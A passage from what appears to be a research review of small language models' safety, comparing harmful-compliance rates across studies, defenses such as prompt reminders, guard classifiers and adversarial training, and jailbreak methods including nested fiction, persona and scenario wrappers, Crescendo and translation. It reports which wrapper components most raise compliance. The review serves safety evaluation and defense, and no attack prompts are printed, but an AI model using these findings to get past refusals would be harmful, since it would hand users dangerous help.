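| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 8 of 137 (5.8%) | 2.9% |

The two columns differ because a model that samples its words at random can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. A user who gets a refusal may only have to ask again. Tests that turn off random sampling, including both of the large surveys, cannot measure this.

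These rates are also high given how strictly d'Aloisio and colleagues define harm. A response counts as harmful only if it is unsafe, addresses the request and contains something useful. In one example, Qwen3.5 0.8B declined to explain how to make a fake banking website, then outlined how legitimate websites are built. A judge that checked only for an opening refusal would have judged the response safe.

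The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 models, the smallest of which are E2B and E4B, improved on earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, while unjustified refusals stayed low. Google tested the models without safety filters, and many people will run them that way. But an improvement over earlier models doesn't show how often E2B will answer a harmful question.

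For slightly older models, several studies allow a direct comparison. The table gives the share of responses judged harmful in each study. The figures from Shaik and colleagues are for the 400 prompts in the HarmBench question set.

| Model | Wang and colleagues | d'Aloisio and colleagues | Shaik and colleagues | Maddula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.4% | 5.6% | 10% | not tested |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.9% | 29.2% | 1% | not tested |
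| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 27.1% | 2.9% | 3% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.1% | not tested | 22% | 3.3% |

Each model's direct-request rate varies between tests because the questions and judges differ. Gemma 3 1B, for example, looks nearly perfect in one column and poor in another. DeepSeek-R1's 3% in Shaik and colleagues' test is particularly misleading, because 92% of its responses were ambiguous or irrelevant and only 5% were safe refusals.

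Shorter questions leave less room for such confusion. Shaik and colleagues also used Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts, and had two large models judge the responses of 16 small ones. Each judge labeled nearly half of the responses harmful and no more than about 6% ambiguous. On 11% of the responses, one judge chose harmful and the other chose safe. Despite these disagreements, the results are strong evidence that many small models answer obviously harmful requests.

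### Tests on phones

Most of these results come from servers or desktop computers. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) quantized seven models to fit on smartphones and tested them there. They were concerned about an ordinary user who downloads a model, notices that it rarely refuses, and starts asking it for harmful information in plain words. They also considered a worse case, in which someone has altered the model so that it becomes harmful only once quantized.

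The direct requests came from two sets of harmful instructions, one of 50 and one of 120. Of the seven models tested, Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 gave unsafe responses to more than 80% of these requests. The other four models were Gemma, Gemma 2, Phi-3.5 mini and Llama 3.2.

The three worst models in these results are old, dating from 2023 (Phi-2 and RedPajama) and 2024 (InternLM-2.5). The judge also only searched each response for typical refusal phrases and counted it as unsafe if it found none, so garbled or irrelevant responses counted as failures too. The true rate of harmful compliance may therefore be lower than 80%, but it is unlikely to be close to zero, since Nakka and colleagues also observed Phi-2 and RedPajama giving accurate answers to harmful questions.

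Wang and colleagues ran a smaller phone test with four models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, entering harmful questions by hand. The models still gave harmful answers. The test did not measure how often they did so, but it supports the assumption that results from a server also hold on a phone.

### Which harms models refuse least

The averages differ widely between Wang and colleagues' risk categories, but they cover all 12 methods, not only direct requests. The intervals in the table show how uncertain each average is.

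| Category | Average attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Government decisions | 60.9% | 51.3–70.5% |
| Illegal activity | 60.4% | 50.9–69.9% |
| Economic harm | 59.8% | 46.2–73.5% |
| Political lobbying | 55.9% | 44.9–66.9% |
| Harm to children | 51.8% | 42.5–61.1% |
| Fraud | 50.1% | 36.2–64.0% |
| Privacy violations | 47.7% | 34.4–61.0% |
| Malware | 40.9% | 38.3–43.5% |
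| Pornography | 38.4% | 20.3–56.4% |
| Financial advice | 38.2% | 24.5–52.0% |
| Physical harm | 37.5% | 18.6–56.3% |
| Legal opinions | 31.3% | 8.1–54.6% |
| Hate speech | 30.4% | 10.6–50.3% |
| Health consultations | 17.5% | 8.9–26.4% |

Wang and colleagues warn that with only five questions per category, the order of neighboring categories means little. The figures for legal opinions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 55%. But the intervals for government decisions and health consultations, at the two ends of the table, do not overlap.

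It is odd that those two categories fall at opposite ends, since Wang and colleagues treat both as unqualified advice. Small models may have learned to be careful about medicine but not about public administration, or the judge may have rated ordinary health advice as harmless. The averages alone can't distinguish these explanations.

The weakest categories also differ between model families. SmolLM models resisted requests for pornography and legal opinions fairly well but did worse in other categories, while StableLM models were weak in most categories except health consultations. An overall rate can therefore hide poor results in the category that matters most for a particular use, such as a homework helper for children.

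### What a safety reminder reveals

The safeguard that uses the fewest computing resources is a reminder in the prompt. Wang and colleagues reminded the model, before and after the user's question, to be responsible and not to produce harmful content. This needs no extra memory and adds almost no delay.

The reminder worked mainly on models that already tended to refuse. In the more robust families, it cut the attack success rate to between 54% and 86% of its original value. It had little effect in the less robust families, and the rate for MobileLLaMA rose slightly. A reminder can't replace refusal training that a model never had, so the size of its effect is a clue to how much of that training the model received.

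From the models' responses to the reminder, Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of what they call security awareness:

- **Strong:** The model refuses or corrects itself. Under an attack that made Qwen2.5 1.5B begin with "Sure", the model went on to identify the request as malicious and changed course.
- **Moderate:** The model mentions the need to be safe but gives the harmful answer anyway, as H2O-Danube2 1.8B Chat did with a direct request.
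- **Weak:** The reminder changes little or nothing, as with the Dolly and MobileLLaMA families.

"Awareness" here describes the model's responses, not its internal representations. The levels are hard to compare because the example of moderate awareness comes from a direct request, while the other two come from attacks. They are still useful for deciding what to do next. For a model at the weak level, Wang and colleagues recommend building in stronger safety mechanisms instead of relying on better instructions.

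The survey did not measure whether reminders also make models refuse harmless questions. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) provides some evidence from a larger model, Qwen2.5 7B, where a reminder reduced the attack success rate by 11.7 percentage points for each point it added to the false refusal rate. A more elaborate defense with several layers reduced the attack success rate by only 2.9 points for each added point of false refusals. The reminder offered a good tradeoff, but it would not help a model that ignores it.

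D'Aloisio and colleagues used a program to search for better combinations of three short safety instructions and several sampling settings, such as how strongly to discourage repeated words. For Qwen3.5 0.8B, it found combinations that produced fewer harmful responses and more relevant ones. However, the program ran a separate search for each of just two prompts, so it isn't clear that the settings would help with other requests.

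### Filters outside the model

A filter checks the user's question before the model receives it, so it can protect a model that almost never refuses. Wang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3-1B, a version of Llama 3.2 1B that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard roughly halved the success rate of most attack methods. For one method, which combines an elaborate template with an optimized string, it reduced the success rate by only 2%.

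Memory is the main obstacle to using the guard on a phone. The guard needed about 2.9 gigabytes, nearly half of the roughly 6 gigabytes available for running models on the phone in Wang and colleagues' test, and the chat model would have to fit in the rest.

Yi and colleagues got much better results with the 8-billion-parameter version, Llama Guard 3-8B. As a filter for four small models, it reduced the success rates of two attacks to between 0% and 2%. But that guard is larger than any of the models it protected. Yi and colleagues also used the same guard to judge the responses, so the filter and the scoring could both have missed the same types of harm.

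A model would have refused some of the requests that its guard blocks. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested guards alongside two models of 31 and 32 billion parameters. The guards flagged refused requests at least as often as answered ones. In one comparison, Llama Guard 3 flagged refused requests 3.4 times as often. The overlap should be smaller for a model like MobileLLaMA, which refuses few requests, but the experiment included no small models.

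Simpler filters have other drawbacks. One method in Wang and colleagues' survey blocks prompts that contain improbable strings of text. It stopped nearly all attacks that append optimized gibberish, but it can't stop direct requests because the researchers set its threshold to let plain harmful questions pass. Another method splits the words of a prompt into unusual pieces. It lowered most attacks' success rate to about 20%, partly by making questions harder to understand. MobiLlama 1B, for example, misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft", and a harmless question could be misread the same way.

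Nakka and colleagues designed LiteLMGuard for phones. It uses a small text classifier based on ELECTRA, a compact language model, to decide whether the chat model should answer a question. They report a defense rate of over 85% against harmful prompts, including jailbreaks. On average, the filter removed at least 87% of the unsafe responses that the models gave without it. The check took 100 to 160 milliseconds on three phones, about 135 on average, so users would hardly notice it.

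LiteLMGuard works with any chat model because it is separate from the model. A filter like this can protect the users of a particular app, but it doesn't make the model itself safer, and anyone who controls the device can run the model without it. Artificial Analysis therefore tests open models without safety classifiers when it calculates its Safety Index, to simulate what a motivated user could do.

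### Training the model to resist

Wang and colleagues applied an adversarial training method called R2D2 to three of the less robust models: H2O-Danube3 500M, StableLM 2 1.6B and H2O-Danube3 4B. R2D2 repeatedly generates new jailbreak prompts and trains the model to refuse them.

The average attack success rate across the 12 methods fell from 58% to 10%. The finished models needed no extra memory and ran no slower, since all the extra work happened during training. These three models had answered between 48.6% and 75.7% of direct requests, so even a 500-million-parameter model that refuses poorly can learn to refuse much better.

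The protection was strongest against attacks similar to the one used in training. The success rate of the attack used in training fell to zero. Two methods that reword the request in natural language still succeeded about 20% of the time, and Crescendo, which begins with harmless questions and escalates over several turns, worked almost as well as before.

Part of the improvement could come from over-refusal, which the survey did not measure. The Crescendo result makes it unlikely that the models refuse everything, because that attack depends on the model continuing to answer. The result also shows a serious gap in the protection, since a patient user could get the same harmful answer through an ordinary conversation.

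## Harmful compliance under role-play and fiction

A role-play prompt asks for the same harmful help as a direct request but surrounds it with a persona, a fictional scene or both. The request is written plainly, without encoding or translation. Refusal training makes an apology the likely continuation of a bare harmful question, but an apology fits much less well after a scene in which an expert is about to deliver a report, followed by instructions for laying out that report. Wei and colleagues call this conflict between refusing and continuing the prompt "competing objectives."

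### Nested fiction

In one attack from Yi and colleagues' survey, the attacker puts the harmful question inside several layers of story and asks the model to continue the plot step by step. The table compares the attack's success rate on each model with that model's average for direct requests.

| Model | Direct requests | Nested fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7.9% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.3% | 52% |
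| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.8% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.0% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.7% | 20% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 1.4% | 22% |
| MiniCPM 1B | 14.5% | 64% |
| MiniCPM 2B | 7.6% | 50% |
| MiniCPM3 4B | 14.1% | 62% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 63.8% | 40% |
| MobiLlama 1B | 21.0% | 4% |

In the Qwen2.5 series, larger models answer fewer direct harmful requests but more of those nested in a story, probably because they follow complicated stories better. The 3-billion-parameter model almost never answers a direct harmful request, yet it gives harmful answers to three quarters of the nested ones. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that size correlated positively with the success of two methods built on elaborate templates (+0.44 and +0.50) across their 59 small models.

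Size does not explain the differences between families. MiniCPM 1B complied more than six times as often as Llama 3.2 1B, and Phi-3 complied less often than a Qwen2.5 model under half its size. MobiLlama complied only 4% of the time, probably because it could not follow the story. Caution does not explain the low rate, since the model answered 21% of direct requests.

The nested-fiction rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per model. The rise from 28% to 76% is far too large to be chance with that many prompts. The two Llama models would differ by only five prompts, which could be due to chance.

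Yi and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM, a defense that gives the model several copies of a prompt with some characters altered and combines the responses. It cut the success rate of nested-fiction attacks from 76% to 10% on Qwen2.5 3B and from 30% to 6% on Phi-3.5 mini. But running several copies multiplies the computation, which is a serious drawback on a phone.

### Human-written templates

Wang and colleagues tested a simpler method that inserts each harmful question into fixed templates written by people. Such templates often, but not always, assign the model a persona, so the results are only indirect evidence about role-play.

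| Model | Direct requests | Human-written templates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.1% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.3% | 31.1% |
| MiniCPM3 4B | 15.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.4% | 37.7% |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 71.4% | 71.7% |
| MobiLlama 1B | 64.3% | 9.1% |

The templates made Gemma 2B, Phi-4-mini and both Llama models less likely to give harmful answers. Developers may have trained these models to refuse well-known templates, or the templates may have confused the models. The rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The templates made no difference for SmolLM 1.7B, which rarely refused even without them.

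Qwen2.5 3B, MiniCPM3 4B and Gemma 2 2B show the failure more clearly, because they refused most plain requests but complied at least twice as often with the templates. Gemma 2 2B was slightly better than the older Gemma 2B at refusing plain requests but far more vulnerable to the templates, so a newer model is not necessarily safer against this kind of prompt.

Personas and fiction can also have very different effects on the same model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested 50 prompts of each type. Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful or partly harmful responses to 2% of the prompts that assigned an unrestricted persona and 82% of those that presented the request as hypothetical, fictional or educational.

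The gap between 2% and 82% is good evidence that hypothetical framing changed the model's responses, but only weak evidence that it made them dangerous. Across all 250 prompts in the study, the judge rated only three of the model's responses (1.2%) as fully harmful. At least 38 of the 41 failures under hypothetical framing were therefore partial, which could mean harmful content with heavy caveats or missing details. In a preliminary check, a non-expert human labeler also found much lower rates of harm than the judge did.

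### Which parts of a role-play prompt matter

Chowdhury and colleagues broke down role-play prompts to find out which parts make models comply with harmful requests. The smallest models they tested were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so none of their results come from small models.

The researchers wrote four role-play wrappers, which presented a request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. Each wrapper had three components: a persona with an assignment, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions about the task, rules and format. They tested all eight combinations of these components, from the bare request to the full wrapper, without changing the wording of the parts they kept.

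For every harmful request, the researchers also wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They put both requests in the same wrapper so they could separate the model's response to the harm from its response to the topic or the story.

The full wrapper raised harmful compliance on AdvBench requests from 1.1% to 92.2% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 4.5% to 90.1% in Llama 3.1 8B. On HarmBench requests, compliance rose from 35.4% to 75.8% in Qwen and from 27.8% to 69.4% in Llama.

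The next table gives results for every combination, averaged over these two models and Gemma 2 9B.

| Components around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
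| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

No component has much effect alone. Their separate effects add up to about 22 percentage points, but the full wrapper raises harmful compliance by 66 points. The scenario adds only 5.4 points to a bare request, but 39.4 when the closing instructions are already there. Testing each component separately would badly underestimate the danger of combining them.

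The table also shows that harmful compliance can differ even when refusal rates are the same. Models refused about 24% of the time both with persona and scenario and with scenario and closing instructions, but gave harmful help 15 percentage points more often with the second combination. The first combination produced more responses that were neither a refusal nor harmful help.

These figures depend on automated judges, which marked 9,302 of 58,496 responses as uncertain in a version of the experiment that added Qwen3 14B. If every response labeled uncertain or "other" were counted in the way least favorable to the findings, the scenario and closing instructions together would still increase harmful compliance, but the extra effect of adding a persona could disappear.

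The wrapper may also cause a model to respond to a harmless request with harmful content. When Chowdhury and colleagues placed harmless requests between the scenario and closing instructions of the security exercise, the judge labeled 31.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses harmful. They could not tell whether the model had produced unsafe content or the judge had misread legitimate security advice.

### Measuring the change inside the model

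Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether role-play stops a model from detecting the harm in a request or only keeps that harm from affecting the answer. Following Zhao and colleagues, they examined hidden states at the tokens of the request and at the template tokens that open the model's turn, just before the answer.

At each place, they averaged the hidden states for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the matching harmless ones. They did this once without the wrapper, which gives a reference contrast *r*, and once with it, which gives a wrapped contrast *δ*. Then they measured how much of the reference contrast remained:

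*score = (δ · r) ÷ (‖r‖² + ε)*

Here *δ · r* is the dot product of the two contrasts, *‖r‖* is the length of *r*, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is called harmfulness retention when measured at the request and refusal transfer when measured at the start of the answer. A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong along its original direction as it was without the wrapper, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction.

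The score can be lower because the wrapped contrast is shorter than the reference or because it points in a different direction. In a made-up example with two dimensions, if the reference *r* is (10, 0) and the wrapped contrast *δ* is (3, 4), the score is 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3. The contrast is half as long as the reference and their cosine similarity is 0.6, and multiplying 0.5 by 0.6 gives the same 0.3.

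The researchers kept only the pairs whose harmful request the model refused without a wrapper, because role-play can only remove a refusal the model would otherwise give. They then compared the pairs where the model complied under role-play with those where it still refused. These are the scores for the two smallest models, averaged over the last quarter of their layers.

| Model and question set | Refusal under role-play | Harmfulness retention | Refusal transfer |
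|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvBench | Lost | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| | Kept | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | Lost | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| | Kept | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | Lost | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| | Kept | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | Lost | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| | Kept | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Harmfulness retention is high whether or not the model still refuses. Refusal transfer is low in both cases, but clearly lower when the model stops refusing. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation, in which the contrast is strong at the request but weak where the answer begins. Most of the loss comes from the contrast shrinking. In Qwen2.5 7B on AdvBench, it kept 88% of its length at the request but only 17% at the start of the answer.

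Part of this pattern arises because the models process text from left to right. Closing instructions that come after the request cannot change the hidden states at the request, only later ones. The persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request and could have weakened the contrast there, so the high scores are some evidence that they did not weaken it much.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. For Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the plain prompts included a short system message that the wrapped prompts lacked, so the wrapper was not the only difference. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition. Some wrappers left almost no refusals to compare, but the gap in refusal transfer remained when the researchers excluded those wrappers.

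The pattern also appeared with automatically generated role-play prompts, as well as the four handwritten wrappers. For the generated prompts that succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B, harmfulness retention was 0.89 and refusal transfer was 0.05. It also extended to a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, where the security-exercise wrapper raised harmful compliance from 2.5% to 34.2%. Cao and colleagues found a similar separation in fine-tuned models, where further training, rather than a prompt, had weakened the refusals.

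### Restoring the lost signal

A weak contrast could occur alongside the loss of refusal without causing it. To test whether it was a cause, Chowdhury and colleagues left the role-play prompt unchanged and added the missing part of the contrast, *r − δ*, to the hidden states at the start of the answer.

This restored most or all of the refusals. With the best setting for each wrapper on AdvBench, Llama 3.1 8B again refused all the requests it had stopped refusing. Qwen2.5 7B refused 71.1% of its own such requests under the academic wrapper and at least 99.5% under the other three. These figures are optimistic because the researchers calculated the missing contrast from the same requests they tested it on, and chose the best layer and strength after seeing the results. They also added 1.5 to 2.5 times the missing amount.

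A stricter test used fixed settings and 258 pairs that were not used to calculate the edit, although most had appeared in earlier analyses. The researchers kept the scenario and closing instructions in place and moved the hidden states toward their average when the scenario was absent. Harmful compliance fell by 36.5 percentage points in Qwen2.5 7B and 54.5 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The edit also increased refusals of harmless requests, from 0% to 13.9% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.4% to 33.9% in Llama 3.1 8B. When the wrapper also included a persona, the edit reduced harmful compliance by only 10.1 and 14.1 points. The experiment is strong evidence that hidden states at the start of the answer influence refusal, but the edit would be a poor defense.

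A narrower edit in Llama 3.1 8B looked more selective. It changed three attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, by replacing their output with their output from the prompt without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.4 points. But the model gave useful help on only 14.3% of those harmless requests before the edit, so there was little helpful behavior to damage.

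The researchers could not establish what these heads detect. Swapping their outputs between different wordings of the same kind of instruction also changed the amount of harmful compliance. The heads affect compliance in this setting, but there is no basis yet for calling them fiction detectors.

### Persona drift as an explanation

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer another account in *The Assistant Axis*. They argue that further training gives a chat model a default character, the helpful assistant, but ties the model to it only loosely. They call movement toward other characters "persona drift". The models they studied, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, are much larger than the small models this report covers.

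To measure drift, researchers had each model play 275 roles and averaged its hidden states while it answered questions in those roles. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the default assistant to get the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how much it is currently behaving like an assistant. Roles such as analyst, reviewer and consultant are near the assistant end, and ghost and bard are near the other.

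Drift can begin without a jailbreak attempt. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code. They moved away from it when an emotionally distressed user sought support or when the user pressed them about their own nature. A model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message, not on its position a turn earlier.

To test whether drifting from the assistant persona makes harmful responses more likely, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The further the model had drifted in the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful response in the second, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Playing a demon also led to more harmful responses than playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

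Personas designed as jailbreaks had much larger effects, producing harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a persona. Lu and colleagues reduced this by limiting how far the hidden states could move from the assistant end. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the limit cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of general ability.

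The two accounts differ on which part of a role-play prompt matters. If drift into another character were the main cause of harmful compliance, the persona should matter most. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, however, a persona alone raised compliance by less than 4 points, while a scenario with closing instructions raised it to 65.8% without any persona. Two of the four personas were also analysts, a role that Lu and colleagues found close to the assistant. A model may therefore be able to comply while staying near its default character.

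Persona drift may still better explain Lu and colleagues' jailbreaks, which used characters likely to agree to harmful requests, such as an extremist who promotes violence. Drift and a weakened harmfulness signal could also be stages of one process, in which taking on a character weakens the signal before the answer begins. Nobody has tested this by measuring both in the same model. Drift more naturally explains a conversation that goes wrong gradually, while a weakened signal better fits a single prompt that mixes an ordinary professional role with a harmful task.

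### Which claims have been tested in small models

Most of the evidence about behavior comes from small models, while all of the evidence about these two internal explanations comes from larger ones.

| Claim | Smallest model tested | Tested below 5 billion parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Nested fiction can defeat refusals that hold for direct requests | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Yes |
| Larger small models can be more vulnerable to elaborate fiction | Qwen2.5 0.5B, compared with 1.5B and 3B | Yes, but the pattern varies by family |
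| Personas and hypothetical framing can have very different effects | Llama 3.2 3B | Yes, in one model with an unvalidated judge |
| The effect of each component depends on the others | Qwen2.5 7B | No |
| The contrast stays strong at the request but weakens before the answer | Qwen2.5 7B | No |
| Restoring the contrast restores refusal | Qwen2.5 7B | No |
| Persona drift makes harmful responses more likely | Gemma 2 27B | No |

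The internal explanations may not apply to every small model. A model that barely understands a request may have no strong harmfulness contrast, and one that answers most direct requests has few refusals for role-play to remove. Qwen2.5 3B would be a good model for testing the explanations because it refuses nearly all of Yi and colleagues' direct requests but complies with most of those set in nested fiction. If its harmfulness retention stayed high under role-play while its refusal transfer fell, the explanation based on a weakened signal would apply to at least one small model.

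## Responses that look safe because the model did not understand

A low attack success rate can mean that a model is careful or that it is incapable. MobiLlama 1B's 4% rate under nested fiction probably reflects incapacity. Counting irrelevant responses separately shows how much incapacity can lower the rate.

Suppose a tester gives a small model 100 harmful prompts. The model answers 10, refuses 25 and responds to the other 65 with irrelevant text.

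*Attack success rate = 10 ÷ 100 = 0.10*

*Compliance among the prompts it understood = 10 ÷ (10 + 25) ≈ 0.29*

A model that answers 10 prompts and refuses 90 has the same attack success rate as the weaker model, but it complies with only 10% of the prompts it understands. If the weaker model could understand all 100 prompts and still complied with the same share of those it understood, it would give about 29 harmful answers instead of 10.

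The 29% is a rough estimate. With 35 prompts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 45%, and the prompts the model understood were probably the simpler ones. The calculation also counts every refusal as understanding, though a model can refuse after recognizing a single alarming word. Even so, the correction can be large for real models. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B had an attack success rate of only 3% in Shaik and colleagues' HarmBench test, where most of its responses were ambiguous or irrelevant. Among the cases with a clear outcome, it complied in roughly three out of every eight.

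### Meaningless text that counts as harmless

Yi and colleagues noticed that some of their worst models seemed to become safer under attack. The table compares direct requests with two of the survey's attacks, one that draws the key word and one that translates the question.

| Model | Direct requests | Word drawn in characters | Translated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 63.8% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
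| MobileLLaMA 1.4B | 30.8% | 31.9% | 7.5% |
| MobiLlama 1B | 21.0% | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.8% | 5.8% | 21.1% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 25.5% |

When the researchers read the responses from TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA and MobiLlama, they found few proper refusals. The models often produced meaningless phrases unrelated to the prompt, which the judge labeled harmless. Depending on the attack, a model must reconstruct a word from its picture or read another language, and these models seem to have been unable to do either.

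Yi and colleagues did not report how many responses were meaningless, and their explanation doesn't account for every result in their table. Drawing the key word with text characters hardly changed the rates for MobileLLaMA and MobiLlama, so those models may have been able to use the rest of the prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation more systematically by having a judge model score each response from 1 to 3 for relevance to the attacker's goal. The model families that best resisted complex attacks had the lowest relevance scores, and their scores dropped the most from direct requests to jailbreaks.

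The MobiLlama family is the clearest case of models that look safe because they did not understand. Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns, succeeded on 1 of 70 questions (1.4%) with the 0.5B model and 6 of 70 (8.6%) with the 1B model. When asked directly, the 0.5B model answered 52.9% of requests and the 1B model answered 64.3%. Crescendo is often effective against large models, and it succeeded on 45.7% of the questions with Qwen3 14B.

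MobiLlama 0.5B's results for other attacks suggest that it loses track of a question placed inside long text. Its rate of harmful answers was between 0% and 2.3% for the two methods that do this, and between 43.7% and 50% for the five that append a short optimized string and leave the question readable. The model will evidently give harmful answers if it can find the question. Wang and colleagues suspect that it handles long inputs poorly.

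Low relevance alone would be weaker evidence that a model did not understand, because a polite refusal doesn't advance the attacker's goal either and might get a low score. But these model families refuse few direct requests, so they probably did not start refusing when the prompts became longer and more confusing.

### Repetition and the quality of harmful answers

Some weak models understand the request and comply, but their answers contain little useful information. To measure this, Wang and colleagues calculated how much of the text was repeated within each response that the judge had labeled harmful.

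*Repetition rate = repeated three-word sequences ÷ all three-word sequences*

Dolly v2 3B had a repetition rate of about 0.8. Printing one six-word sentence five times would give roughly the same rate, since 22 of the 28 three-word sequences would repeat an earlier one. Most of the less robust families had rates above 0.4, while the two larger baselines were below 0.05. In one example, a TinyLlama model was asked for guidance on injuring people and only repeated generic phrases, without the details an attacker would need.

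Repetition can also distort other measures of quality. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and a repeated sentence is highly predictable. The survey's coherence score measures how similar neighboring sentences are, so identical sentences get the highest possible score. Dolly and Fox therefore looked exceptionally fluent by both measures, which Wang and colleagues identified as an artifact of the repetition.

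A repetitive answer is less dangerous when the harm depends on detailed instructions, since a user could probably learn more from a web search. Repetition offers less protection against harms that need only a sentence or two, such as an insult or a threatening message. Testing without random sampling may also have exaggerated the problem, because models get stuck in loops more easily that way.

This limit does not apply to every small model. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 could produce fluent harmful responses without such repetition. D'Aloisio and colleagues counted many harmful responses from Qwen3.5 0.8B, and a response had to contain something useful to be counted. Poor quality therefore protects users mainly from older and weaker models.

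### Size, ability and the effect of an upgrade

If a lack of ability protects weak models from complex attacks, more capable models should be more vulnerable to them. Wang and colleagues checked this across their 59 small models with rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means models with more of a trait always have higher attack success rates, −1 means they always have lower ones, and 0 means there is no consistent relation.

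| Trait | Direct requests | Crescendo (several turns) | Average over 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.21 (not significant) | +0.41 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| General ability (MMLU) | −0.71 | +0.54 | −0.33 (borderline) |
| Reasoning (ARC-c) | −0.45 | +0.59 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Amount of training text | −0.49 | +0.14 (not significant) | −0.24 (not significant) |

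Model size has almost no relation to the average attack success rate, partly because larger models did slightly better on direct requests but clearly worse on Crescendo. The contrast is sharper for general ability, measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Models with higher MMLU scores gave fewer harmful answers to direct requests but more under Crescendo.

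The MMLU scores also support the idea that some models failed to understand. The TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA and MobiLlama models scored between 24.7% and 27.3%, about what random guessing among four options would produce. They probably could not follow a conversation that hides its purpose for several turns.

These correlations do not establish causation. Wang and colleagues took the ability scores from developers' papers and model cards, which lack results for some models. The 59 models are also not independent, since seven are versions of TinyLlama. Developers of stronger models may put more work into refusal training, which would explain the −0.71 correlation without any direct effect of ability. The rise under Crescendo is harder to explain that way, because better refusal training should reduce harmful answers there too.

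The pattern matters when a developer replaces a small model with a better one. The table shows what changed in three of the survey's comparisons between such models. AutoDAN is the method that evolves a long jailbreak text.

| Change | Direct requests | AutoDAN | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, from 270M to 1B | 12.9% → 22.9% | 0% → 87.1% | 31.4% → 44.3% |
| SmolLM2, from 135M to 1.7B | 47.1% → 44.3% | 0% → 61.4% | 24.3% → 40.0% |
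| Phi-3-mini, from a 4k to a 128k context | 14.3% → 17.1% | 17.1% → 32.9% | 37.1% → 48.6% |

Gemma 3 270M had the lowest average attack success rate of all 59 models, 20.1%. The 1B version was much more vulnerable, so the low rate is not proof of strong safety training. The two Phi-3 models have the same number of parameters and differ mainly in context length. The version with the longer context can process a long jailbreak that the other might cut off or lose track of.

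Upgrades don't always have this effect. From Llama 3.2 1B to 3B, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, and Crescendo succeeded on only one more question. Yet Jaiswal and colleagues found the expected reversal in the same two models. On 94 prompt-injection prompts, the 1B model failed 29 times and the 3B model never did. On longer and more complex jailbreaks, the 1B model gave harmful responses in 7 of the 42 runs it completed, compared with 36 of 52 for the 3B model.

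A developer who improves a model's understanding therefore needs to improve its refusals too. Testing the new model only with direct requests would miss the problem, because a more capable model tends to do better on those. The developer should also repeat the multi-turn and long-prompt tests, even if the old model passed them easily.

### Questions in less common languages

Translation can have opposite effects on weak and strong models. *SomaliBench Eval* describes earlier work in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training text got past GPT-4's safeguards. This failure, called mismatched generalization, requires a model that can read the language, which a small model may not be able to do.

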